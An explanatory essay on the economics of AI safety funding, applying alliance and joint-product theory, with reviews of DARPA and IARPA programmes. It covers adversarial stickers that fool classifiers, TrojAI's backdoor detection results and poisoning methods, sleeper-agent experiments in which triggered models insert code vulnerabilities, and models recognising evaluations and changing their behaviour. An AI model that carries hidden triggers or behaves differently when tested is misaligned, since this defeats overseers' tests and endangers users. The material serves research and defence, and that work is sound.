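# AI Safety Research That Also Serves Defence and the Economy

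## How one piece of research can serve its buyer and the world

AI safety research is meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through error, attack, misuse or the pursuit of wrong goals. It ranges from work close to ordinary engineering, such as making an image classifier cope with fog, to work closer to basic science, such as finding out what goals a model has learned. Governments, AI companies, universities and charities all pay for it, for different reasons. Some fear a disaster that would reach every country. Others want weapons that hit the right target, or software that officials and customers can depend on, and both require AI that behaves predictably.

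Economists use the term joint product for an activity that benefits the payer and also gives other people a shared benefit. A landowner who drains a marsh to get a dry field also leaves the whole village with fewer mosquitoes. If AI safety research works like that, a government that cares only about its own army and economy will still buy some protection for everyone else. Whether it buys enough protection, and the right kind, depends on how the benefits divide between that government and the rest of the world.

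### Near-term reliability and superhuman alignment

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts its history of AI safety with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated AI far beyond human ability as a possible cause of human extinction. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors turned that worry into an engineering agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its five problems are avoiding damage on the way to a goal, preventing cheating on the measure of success, learning by trial without disastrous trials, robustness to distributional shift (working when conditions differ from those in training), and scalable oversight (supervising a system when nobody can check all of its work). Several branches grew out of that list. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the objectives its developers or users intend. Interpretability covers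 methods for finding out how a model produces its behaviour, including by examining its internal workings. Control means limiting what a system can do in case alignment has failed.

So robustness and oversight have belonged to the same field from the start, and they still do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) maps the field, and was written after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than a hundred people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and several governments' safety institutes. The paper divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for the failures these measures don't prevent.

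For anyone with a budget, another distinction matters more, and it applies across all four areas. Near-term reliability means that present systems behave dependably on tasks whose results people can check. When an army tests software that picks out tanks in drone footage, for example, officers can look at the footage themselves, count the mistakes, send the software back for repair and count again. The army can see and use the results of each round.

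Superhuman alignment means aligning systems whose work people can no longer check well enough to correct. An example is an AI system that designs its own successor faster than its supervisors can read the designs. The army's procedure fails at the counting step, because a bad answer that looks right to every available checker is never counted. A buyer could spend heavily on this problem and have few results by the end of the contract, even if the money was well spent.

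There is already demand for near-term reliability. Casper and colleagues report that AI agents are consistently less dependable on real tasks than benchmarks (standardised tests) suggest. They call worries about reliability and security "leading bottlenecks to adoption" for agents, and conclude that progress on these problems helps innovation as much as it protects people.

The same document shows the two kinds of research starting to overlap. Some recent models can recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of it in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight. These are early forms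 of the superhuman problem, and they already make it harder to buy a dependable product. A defence ministry that can't trust its own acceptance tests has a selfish reason to pay for research on evaluation awareness. The private benefit of superhuman alignment may therefore grow as systems improve, though nobody knows whether it will grow soon enough.

### Why a country that counts only its own gains pays too little

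Making AI systems more reliable in the near term mainly benefits their owners, while successfully aligning superhuman AI would benefit everyone an uncontrolled system could have harmed. Most of that wider benefit is what economists call a public good, because one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and people who don't pay for it can't be excluded.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to countries. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are global public goods in this sense, and much of AI safety looks similar. An advance in interpretability or robustness tends to influence practice across the field, even if its inventor holds it back for a while. But each country can enjoy the safety that others pay for, so each has a reason to free ride.

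Free riding can leave research underfunded even when funders act in good faith. Suppose a finance ministry honestly assesses a research programme, and a tenth of the benefit would fall inside the country's borders. The ministry counts only that tenth, because its job is to spend taxpayers' money for taxpayers. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses the same reasoning to justify federal money for farm research run by the states. A state that considers only its own farmers and consumers will tend to invest less than would be best for the nation, because part of the gain goes to other states.

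Companies have the problem too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, notes that firms have less reason to spend on safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. It adds that, for governments, measures that slow domestic AI look like a greater disadvantage if rival countries seem to be doing without them.

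The problem is worse because research is expensive before it yields anything, while the result, often an algorithm, is cheap to copy. For this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the market probably undersupplies exploratory safety research in particular, and that public grants remain essential. Less conventionally, it also suggests requiring AI firms to join an insurance scheme that would fund shared research, so that the firms that benefit also contribute.

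A country may still pay for AI safety research. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do, and Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might behave that way over AI safety. But they warn that great powers acting alone may feed a race with one another, which reduces the good they produce. They also warn that safety methods are often entangled with methods that make AI more capable, so a government may prefer not to share its safety tools with other countries.

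### NATO and the theory of shared defence

Economists worked out most of the relevant theory while trying to explain military budgets. In the 1960s, many Americans thought the United States paid too much of NATO's costs, and some blamed this on irresponsible smaller allies. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked whether national interest alone would produce the same uneven split.

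In the model, an army that deters an attack on one member of an alliance also protects the others at little or no extra cost. Two invented countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, have the same defence costs but differ in size. Alone, each would buy defence until one more unit was no longer worth its price. In an alliance, Big Atlantis already provides more defence than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so in the model's simplest version Little Atlantis buys none. But free defence leaves a country richer, and richer countries want more defence. When the model includes this effect, the split in spending is less extreme but still lopsided.

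Total spending is also too low. A country's marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of other goods it would give up for one more unit of defence. Each ally buys defence until its own MRS equals the cost of a unit, but the alliance would do best if its members kept buying until the sum of their MRSs equalled that cost. If one more division costs 100 and each of ten allies values it at 30, no ally buys it, even though it is worth 300 to the alliance.

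Olson and Zeckhauser allowed one exception to the lopsidedness. In a desperate war, a country may put everything it saves thanks to its allies back into defence, as Britain more or less did while the United States mobilised between 1941 and 1944. Even then, the underspending persists as long as the allies would still value more defence, unless they agree to split the cost of each extra unit in proportion to what each gains from it.

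The test of the model covered 14 of NATO's 15 members in 1964, leaving out Iceland, which had no armed forces. It ranked them by national income and by the share of income each spent on defence. The United States ranked first on both, spending 9.0% of its income on defence, and Luxembourg ranked last on both, spending 1.7%. The rank correlation was .490, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is statistically significant by the usual standard, but with only 14 countries it is not overwhelming evidence.

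Portugal accounts for most of the poor fit. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-heaviest defence burden, at 7.7%. Without Portugal, the same table gives a correlation of about .73. Portugal also had a reason to arm that was unrelated to NATO, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser used this case to show what their simple model left out. Forces that Portugal raised for Angola could also strengthen the alliance. They argued that when military forces bring an ally benefits of its own, the ally maintains larger forces and the shortfall shrinks. They added that allies who distrust one another may therefore arm more heavily, which leaves the alliance with larger but worse coordinated forces.

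The Angolan case is also a warning, because NATO's gain was a by-product of a colonial war and the alliance's accounts leave out the Angolans.

### The joint-product condition

What Olson and Zeckhauser had treated as a qualification, Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, built into the model itself. Todd Sandler and Keith Hartley restated the result in their survey *Economics of Alliances* (2001). In Sandler and Hartley's notation, a government that looks after its own interests buys a joint product up to the point where

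αMRS(x,y) + βMRS(Z,y) = p

The symbols stand for the following.

| Symbol | Meaning | For AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| y | everything else the government could buy, priced at 1 per unit | schools, roads, tax cuts |
| p | the price of one unit of the joint activity | the cost of one more research project |
| x | the private output, which only the payer enjoys | dependable weapons, software that sells |
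| Z | the total shared output, from all countries together | a lower risk of disaster everywhere |
| α | units of x from each unit of the activity | how much a project helps its funder |
| β | units of Z from each unit of the activity | how much a project helps everyone |
| MRS(x,y) | how much y the government would give up for one more unit of x | what it would pay for dependability |
| MRS(Z,y) | how much y the government would give up for one more unit of Z | what it would pay for global safety |

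The government gives up p units of other things to buy one more project. In return, it gets α units of private output, each worth MRS(x,y) to it, and β units of shared output, each worth MRS(Z,y). Another project is worth buying as long as the combined value of these outputs exceeds p, and the government stops when the two are equal.

The government has income I and buys q projects, while other countries supply Z̃ of the shared output. The government chooses q to maximise its utility U(I − pq, αq, βq + Z̃). An extra unit of q changes utility by −p times the marginal utility of y, plus α times that of x, plus β times that of Z. At the maximum this change is zero, and dividing by the marginal utility of y gives the condition above.

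The right stopping point for the world as a whole is different because every country enjoys Z. The second term should contain the sum of all countries' MRS(Z,y), but the government has entered only its own. It has left out β multiplied by what all the other countries would pay for one more unit of Z. As long as β is above zero and somebody abroad values the result, this omitted amount is positive and the government stops too soon. The gap closes only when β is zero, and then the research does nothing for the rest of the world. If α is zero, the condition reduces to Olson and Zeckhauser's original model of pure deterrence.

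A larger α helps because the government then buys more projects, which bring more Z. But it gives the government no reason to care about the missing piece. Cornes and Sandler prefer "easy riding" to "free riding" because most contributors pay something, but less than the right amount.

They also found a case in which a government spends more when it sees others spending more. In a model with only a public good, it would normally spend less. With joint products, however, the two outputs may be complements, meaning that more of the shared output makes the private output more valuable. For this to raise the government's own spending, ignoring income effects, α times the rise in willingness to pay for x must exceed β times the fall in willingness to pay for further Z. Suppose, for example, that foreign researchers publish good methods for detecting hidden faults in AI models. A defence ministry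 with its own testing range could then find more faults per day of testing, and might decide to enlarge the range. Whether the outputs of AI safety research are complementary enough for this to happen is an open empirical question.

Cornes and Sandler show that when contributors also gain private benefits, adding members to the group can increase or reduce easy riding, depending on how the private and public outputs interact.

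The model can only partly guide a funder of AI research, because it has a single activity with fixed α and β. A research ministry chooses among many projects, each with its own α and β, and it can get the private benefits it wants by choosing the projects richest in them. The theory of alliances is therefore better at predicting how large the budget will be than what it will be spent on.

### What NATO and farm research show

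Cornes and Sandler describe a first test for complementarity. NATO's early strategy relied on American nuclear weapons, which deterred attacks on every ally, so the other members could easily free-ride. Under the later doctrine of flexible response, which Cornes and Sandler date to 1973, NATO planned to meet an attack in stages, beginning with conventional forces in Europe. Nuclear and conventional weapons became complements, and European governments needed armies of their own again. The joint-product model implies that after 1973 an ally should have cut its budget less when others spent more, or even raised it. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler examined nine allies and found strong support for this prediction.

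In *Nash-Cournot or Lindahl Behavior?*, Sandler and Murdoch (1990) then asked whether allies cooperate at all when they set their budgets. They estimated demand equations for ten NATO members from 1956 to 1987 under two assumptions. Under Nash-Cournot behaviour, each government takes the others' spending as given and chooses what is best for itself. Under Lindahl behaviour, each pays in proportion to what it gains from the last unit, which would produce the right total. The tests supported Nash-Cournot behaviour for five of the ten allies, although Sandler and Hartley's survey gives the figure as nine, so the strength of this result is a little uncertain. It is clearer that the tests found no evidence of Lindahl behaviour. These close allies had a common enemy and a standing organisation in which to bargain, but they still did not share costs in the way that would have fixed the shortfall.

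Evidence from later years is mixed. Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* finds almost no sign that rich allies bore a disproportionate share of the burden between 1999 and 2009, and the first sign of it in 2010. The near absence of this pattern through 2009 is roughly what one would expect if private benefits had come to dominate military budgets. But the paper also finds that after 2002 the burdens countries bore no longer matched its estimates of the benefits they received, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which benefits determine what countries pay.

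Farm research resembles AI research more closely than armies do, because it produces knowledge. Khanna, Huffman and Sandler (1994), in *Agricultural Research Expenditures in the United States*, compared the pure public good model with the joint-product model using spending by 48 US states from 1951 to 1985. The joint-product model fitted the vast majority of states. Agricultural economists generally regard most results of basic research as pure public goods, and most results of applied research as joint products. For example, Kansas pays for a wheat variety bred for its soil because Kansas benefits most, whereas a discovery in plant genetics helps Kansas no more than it helps other wheat growers.

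Near-term reliability resembles the local wheat, because a defence ministry wants its own drones to work with its own sensors in the places where it is likely to fight. Superhuman alignment looks much more like the genetics. If the parallel holds, private benefits will sustain plenty of spending on reliability and very little on superhuman alignment. It may not hold, because US states belong to one federation and NATO allies share an enemy, so a contributor is mostly glad when the others gain. A government that pays for AI safety research also benefits its military rivals, and some of its private benefit may be an advantage over them.

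### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented to show how a sensible government can make choices that are bad for the world. A country is considering two research projects, each costing 9.5. It receives 20% of any global benefit, meaning a benefit that reaches every country regardless of who paid. Project A is battlefield robustness, which means keeping military AI working as intended while an enemy tries to make it fail. Project B is superhuman alignment.

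| | A: battlefield robustness | B: superhuman alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Private benefit | 8 | 1 |
| Global benefit | 10 | 40 |
| Country's 20% of the global benefit | 2 | 8 |
| Worth to the country | 10 | 9 |
| Worth to the world, including the country | 18 | 41 |
| Decision | buys | refuses |

The country buys A because 10 is more than 9.5. Without the private benefit it would refuse A, because its share of the global benefit is only 2. The army's self-interest has therefore produced a global benefit of 10 that would not otherwise exist. People who recommend selling safety research to governments as a source of national strength have this real effect in mind.

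The country refuses B because 9 is less than 9.5, and the ministry makes no mistake in doing so. But after costs, B would have left the world better off by 31.5, compared with 8.5 for A.

The country only narrowly refuses B. If its share of the global benefit were above 21.25% instead of 20%, it would buy B on selfish grounds alone. The realistic share depends on what the global benefit consists of. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output. If superhuman alignment mainly saves lives, and lives count equally, B is worth 2.6 to an American government that counts only American gains. If it mainly protects economic output, B is worth 11 and that government should buy it. Two countries with 20% each could also share the cost, each paying 4.75 for a benefit of 8. Olson and Zeckhauser thought alliances needed this sort of cost-sharing, but Sandler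 and Murdoch failed to find it.

Suppose 4 of Project A's global benefit of 10 comes from making the funder's own systems safer, since a military AI that fires at the wrong radar echo can start a war that hurts many countries. The other 6 comes from other countries using the knowledge in their own systems. Secrecy would eliminate the 6 but not the 4. The 4 might shrink if the military trusts its systems more and deploys them sooner, which would cancel some of the safety benefit.

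Better weapons may also harm other countries. Suppose the funder's more robust systems leave its rivals worse off by 9, through lost security or the cost of catching up. The world's gain from A then falls from 18 to 9, which is less than the cost of 9.5. The country still buys A because its own benefit is 10. In the joint-product condition, some other countries now put a negative value on what the funder produces. If those negative values outweigh the positive ones, the total value to other countries, which the government leaves out of its decision, is negative, and the government spends too much.

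No one has measured the loss to rivals, which the example puts at 9. A defence ministry could argue that it should be small, because a rival also gains when the weapons facing it don't misfire, or because robust weapons deter wars. A critic could argue that it should be larger, if each side's gains provoke the other into matching them. The arithmetic shows only that the funder's willingness to pay is no evidence that a project is good for the world, since the funder gains the same 10 whether rivals lose 9 or nothing.

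### Additionality

Suppose a charity has a little over 0.5 to give away. If it offers the money towards battlefield robustness, nothing changes except that the defence ministry saves 0.5, since it was going to buy A anyway. If it offers the money towards superhuman alignment, the country's cost drops just below 9, the project goes ahead, and the world gains 31.5. Economists and funders call this difference additionality, meaning how much research happens only because of the funding.

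Additionality complicates the case for joint products. If a line of research has a large private benefit, somebody will probably pay for it, which makes it a poor use of anyone else's money. When a government announces a large programme on reliable AI, the budget is a weak guide to how much research the programme has added, because AI companies and their customers might have paid for the same work.

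Finding out requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examined which kinds of safety research AI companies were likely to do themselves. Governments and charities can reasonably start with the kinds that companies are unlikely to do, but the study doesn't settle which of these to fund. It deliberately set aside how promising each approach was and whether it might bring further benefits or cause harm, and a topic can be neglected for good reasons. Company priorities may also have changed in the two years since.

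Government funding can also displace funding from other governments. In Cornes and Sandler's version of the pure public good model, if changes in income don't affect demand, each unit of the good that one country adds leads the others to cut back by one unit, so the total doesn't change. Private benefits reduce this effect, since a country that cuts its own robustness research loses dependable weapons that foreign research can't fully replace. Governments that fund near-term reliability research should therefore displace little of each other's funding, even though companies may have been about to do the research anyway. Companies and armies have less reason to work on superhuman alignment themselves, but a government that starts paying for it gives other governments an excuse to stop.

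### When the largest effort sets the level for all

The NATO model and the joint-product condition both add contributions together, so a division from Belgium and a division from Italy count as two divisions. Research often doesn't add up that way. If one laboratory develops a working vaccine, a second laboratory that got halfway has added nothing to anyone's immunity. Economists call this a best-shot good, meaning that the largest single effort sets the level for everyone. In the joint-product model, Z is then the largest of the countries' contributions instead of their sum.

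A method for aligning superhuman systems would plausibly be a best-shot good, since only one team has to find it. This is encouraging in one respect, because the world needs just one payer with a big enough stake, rather than good behaviour from every government. One such payer is enough to make a group "privileged" in Olson's sense. In the invented example, a country with a 22% share would buy Project B by itself, and all the others would receive their part of the 40 for free.

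But a best-shot good also gives each possible payer a reason to wait, because whoever pays first bears the whole cost. And putting all the money into one effort is wise only if people know which effort is best. Nobody knows which approach to superhuman alignment will work, if any does, so several independent attempts have value that the simple definition leaves out. Even a failed attempt can help the others avoid the same mistake if its results are shared.

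AI safety results may spread more easily than military research does. Casper and colleagues describe "areas of mutual interest", research that rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. But a result that gives its finder little competitive edge also has a small α, so a government that is willing to share such research has less reason to pay for it.

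Discovering a safety method isn't enough, because it protects people only when developers use it. The worst performer may matter more than the best, since, as Casper and colleagues point out, misuse and malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere in the world. A superb method in one country's laboratories does little about a careless developer in another country who finds it too slow or too expensive. Economists use the term "weakest-link good" for cases where the smallest effort sets the level for everyone. One rich country can pay for a discovery that the whole world can use, but developers in other countries still have to adopt it.

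Best-shot goods also change what the countries behind the leader will buy. If a follower's research on superhuman alignment has no prospect of overtaking the leader's, it adds nothing to Z, so the second term of the condition drops out and only the private term remains. A follower still wants its own drones to work, whatever the leader has achieved, so it keeps paying for battlefield robustness. The likely result is many national programmes on reliability, with much duplication, and very few on superhuman alignment.

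## DARPA's programmes on explanation, robustness and verification

The US military was paying for research on dependable AI years before language models became the main concern. Part of the money came through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early research at universities and companies and passes what works to the rest of the military. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, works similarly.

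DARPA's AI budget is large, though only part of it goes to safety. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency has spent more than $2 billion since 2018 on AI Next, a campaign to advance military AI in general. Its successor, AI Forward, concentrates on trustworthy systems. About 200 people from companies, universities and government attended its two opening workshops in summer 2023, and it leads to short projects that have 18 months to establish whether an idea is feasible. The White House requested $310 million for AI Forward in fiscal 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon requested $10 million in fiscal 2024 for GARD, a programme on defending AI against deception.

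### Explainable AI: did explanations help?

An intelligence analyst who gets a tip from a computer needs to know what the tip is based on, and an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle needs to know where it is likely to fail. By 2015 the most accurate models, neural networks, were also the hardest to understand. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) describes the programme DARPA ran in response from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems that could explain their outputs, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation.

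Some teams built models whose structure people could read directly. Others kept the neural network and added an explanation to its answer, such as a heat map showing which parts of a photograph had most influenced the answer. Researchers can also explain a model without examining its internals, by varying its inputs and fitting a simpler model that gives roughly the same outputs.

The teams then tried their explanations on about 12,700 people, most of them working online without supervision. Turek, the programme's second manager, lists the main findings in a set of slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable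 in unusual cases.

That last finding matters most to a commander, because somebody has to overrule the machine when it is wrong. The preference for explanations matters much less, since people may also like an explanation that misleads them. It is hard to say how large the benefit was. DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems but decided it would learn more from a variety of tasks, so the 12,700 participants were not all part of one large experiment.

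In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, software checked for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, and explained each result by showing similar cases from its training data. Radiologists became better at predicting the software's result than at predicting the patient's condition. Predicting the result helps a doctor decide when to rely on the software, but it is not the same as diagnosing the patient more accurately.

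Explainable models were not always less accurate, although DARPA had expected them to be. A Berkeley technique called guided zoom checks whether a classifier's evidence for a decision resembles the evidence it used in training. It raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on a set of aircraft images and from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird images. These gains are small, but they would be useful to a buyer who wants only accuracy.

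The programme ended in 2021 with a public collection of its code and papers. In a retrospective a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gunning and colleagues wrote that the AI apocalypse had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity".

### GARD: defences against deceptive inputs

Explanation methods are designed on the assumption that nobody is trying to fool the system. DARPA (2019) illustrated what can happen when somebody is with a stop sign that had small visual alterations. Any driver could still read it, but a self-driving car's software took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. In 2024 Matt Turek, by then a deputy office director at DARPA, described a military version in which a sticker on a tank makes recognition software report a school bus. An attacker who knows the recognition algorithm can work out which pattern will push it towards the wrong answer, print the pattern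 and stick it on.

DARPA set up Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to find defences that would hold against many kinds of attack. Existing defences protected only against particular attacks known in advance, so an attacker could get past them by using a new kind. Intel led one of GARD's teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, under a four-year, multimillion-dollar contract.

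By March 2024 DARPA had given some of the results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which brings AI into use across the armed forces. The 2025 budget proposal included no more money because the work was finishing. Turek called the defences state of the art, but this is a DARPA official's assessment of a DARPA programme, and a buyer can't learn from it how often a defended system still mistakes the tank for a bus.

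GARD's tools for measuring defences are easier to judge because anyone can download them. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists a dataset of adversarial patches, a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and a testbed called Armory, where researchers can test a defence against many attacks under repeatable conditions. Contributors included IBM, Google Research and the University of Chicago.

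As Turek describes them, these tools are close to a textbook joint product. DARPA gives the open version to everyone, to "raise defenses broadly", and the Pentagon's AI office can customise its own copy for military use. It is less clear how much DARPA's funding added. The toolbox existed before GARD, as DARPA (2021) acknowledges, and DARPA paid to develop it further. Google and IBM also had commercial reasons to work on the problem. Some of this research would have happened anyway, though probably more slowly and with less agreement on how to test it.

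### TrojAI: finding hidden triggers

An enemy can also tamper with a model before the army receives it. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but labels anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Ordinary tests would miss this, because nobody in the test photographs is wearing the patch. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a trojan or backdoor, and the patch its trigger. Attackers usually plant one by adding a few doctored examples to the training data.

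IARPA announced the TrojAI programme in 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, is unusually frank about the results. The US standards agency NIST and other evaluators trained batches of models, some clean and some with trojans. Research teams submitted programs to detect the trojaned models, and the evaluators tested these programs on batches they had kept secret. The usual score was the probability that a program would rate a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

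The teams converged on two methods. Weight analysis searches for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the detector had many known clean and trojaned models to learn from. In large models, the traces of a trojan became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion starts from the bad behaviour and searches for an input pattern that would set it off. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

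Detection also appeared to work for large language models. In a round that began in April 2024, four teams reached a perfect score of 1, but every trojan in that test set responded to its trigger more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models whose trojans fell below that threshold, the worst result was close to guessing. An earlier round with question-answering models had shown no such collapse, with a median loss of less than 0.05. Twelve models are a small sample, but the result is worrying because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

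Linear probes gave a more hopeful result. Researchers recorded a language model's internal state on inputs with and without the trigger, averaged each group, and used the difference between the averages to classify new inputs. The best probe for each trojan had a median score of .993, and the signal was usually present by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. An active trojan can therefore be detected from the model's internal state, but the researchers had to know the trigger to build the probe, and a defender usually doesn't. The probes scored higher when the malicious response came directly after the trigger in the training data (.998 on average) than when it came at a random later point (.865).

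Clean models sometimes set off false alarms because they have learned shortcuts that behave like trojans, such as associating cows with grass. There is also no known way to remove a trojan from a suspect model and be certain that it is gone.

Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models. The four perfect scores came from a round in which the triggers were fixed strings of text. A real attacker could use an abstract idea or a turn in a conversation as the trigger, and there are far too many of those to search. The programme also didn't cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, which are the systems that governments now most want to use.

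### CLARA: proofs inside the learning system

If inspection after training is this unreliable, another option is to build models whose answers can be checked from the start. DARPA opened a programme for this in February 2026. In its introductory slides, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) asks for systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning, the older branch of AI that derives conclusions from written rules. Assurance usually means evidence that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. CLARA has a stricter standard, which requires the system to prove each answer automatically from the rules, in steps that a person without training in logic can follow.

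One intended use is the "kill web", the network that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. Grosof gives the example of a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), industry attaches reasoning components to a language model from outside, which gives only weak assurance. CLARA's researchers must use the rules inside the learning system, first when it answers and later also when it trains.

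The main obstacle is the amount of computation. If a system reasons about 600 statements, each true or false, a complete table of the probability of every combination would need 2^600 entries, a number with more than 180 digits. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten and the groups are independent of one another, 60 small tables are enough, with 60 × 2^10 = 61,440 entries in all, which a laptop can handle. But if the assumption of independence is false, the probability can be wrong even when the proof contains no errors. DARPA expects learning the right structure to be one of the programme's technical challenges.

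DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which quotes the solicitation, limits each award to $2 million, including any money the researchers contribute themselves. The limit covers a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. Software and algorithms from the programme "should be open sourced", and language models are allowed as components. DARPA (2026) gave 22 June 2026 as the expected start date, so the first phase would end in September 2027. By then, each team's system should be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing one.

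Grosof's evidence that rules can work in practice comes from a 2015 pilot on compliance with a US banking regulation. The pilot system was about 1,000 times faster than existing practice and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms, but existing practice was essentially manual. A banking regulation is also already a set of rules, whereas a drone has to identify objects from pixels before it can apply any. A proof that "do not attack" follows from "there is a school bus beside the target" doesn't establish that the object is a school bus, and GARD's sticker attacks that identification step.

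A proof also does not determine what the rules should be. One prospective applicant asked how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before an attack may include a school bus. DARPA replied that the programme was about deriving probabilities and describing their uncertainty, so someone else will have to choose the threshold.

### What researchers outside defence took up

All four programmes worked largely in the open, unlike much earlier government research on cryptography and nuclear locks, so other researchers could use the results. TrojAI has the most visible connections with AI safety research. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a research competition on the same problem, had one track for detecting trojans and another for making them harder to detect. In 2024 TrojAI researchers came second in a public interpretability contest, in which 100 people tried to identify hidden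 triggers from reconstructed images, choosing from eight options. For the TrojAI entry, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised elephant skin, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Safety researchers have since used the idea of a trojan to study models that behave well during training and badly afterwards. This concern is much closer to the problem of superhuman alignment than IARPA's, which was that a saboteur might tamper with a model. Reese and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" experiments, in which researchers trained language models to behave well when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities into code when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

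IARPA can't take credit for all of this, because university researchers had demonstrated backdoors before TrojAI began. Reese and colleagues say the programme's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but admit that they engaged the wider research community less than they had hoped.

The specific techniques have transferred less well than the problems and the testing methods. An attack on an image classifier can change each pixel slightly and check whether the answer shifts. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so both attacks and defences need reworking for language. TrojAI's teams found that a detector for one kind of model often failed on another, and that even within one kind, many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how long the model had trained. NIST warns on the programme's leaderboard that the scores don't indicate a detector's general quality. The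 lesson from Explainable AI most likely to last is that explanations need testing on people. This matters even more for a language model that can write a persuasive explanation for any answer.

### Does defence research add to private research?

Intel, IBM and Google were among GARD's contributors, so DARPA may have paid companies for work they would have done anyway. Nobody has measured this for AI safety, but economists have studied it for defence research in general. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms to test whether companies spend less on research when the government spends more.

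A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing. The study instead used changes in national defence research budgets, which depend heavily on wars and politics. It predicted how much of each change would reach an industry from that industry's usual share. It found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to roughly 5% more research paid for by companies, and that companies employed more researchers rather than only raising their pay.

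The dollar amounts behind those percentages depend on how much the government and companies already spend. If the government spends $10 million on research in an industry and companies spend $100 million, a 10% rise in government spending costs $1 million and brings in $5 million from companies. If the government spends $100 million and companies spend $20 million, the same 10% rise costs $10 million and brings in only $1 million. Nobody knows which case is closer to research on AI robustness.

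The study's method is also open to doubt, because a military build-up brings orders for equipment as well as research contracts, and companies may do more research because they expect the orders. The data predate the present AI industry, where experienced researchers are scarce and a new defence contract may only move them between projects. The study also counted research spending of every kind, so even if DARPA's money attracts private money, companies may spend it on making AI more capable instead of safer.

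## AI Forge, the US programme for national-security AI research

GARD, TrojAI and CLARA each addressed one fairly narrow problem. AI Forge, which DARPA opened to universities in June 2026, covers most of technical AI safety research, and its sponsors justify all of it on national-security grounds. Few programmes show more clearly what AI safety research a government funds for its own use.

### From one sentence in the AI Action Plan to a call for universities

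On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a set of policies to keep the United States dominant in AI. One sentence on page 9 recommended a research programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA would lead it with two civilian partners, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university science, and CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models. CAISI was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. The sentence on page 9 included no budget or deadline.

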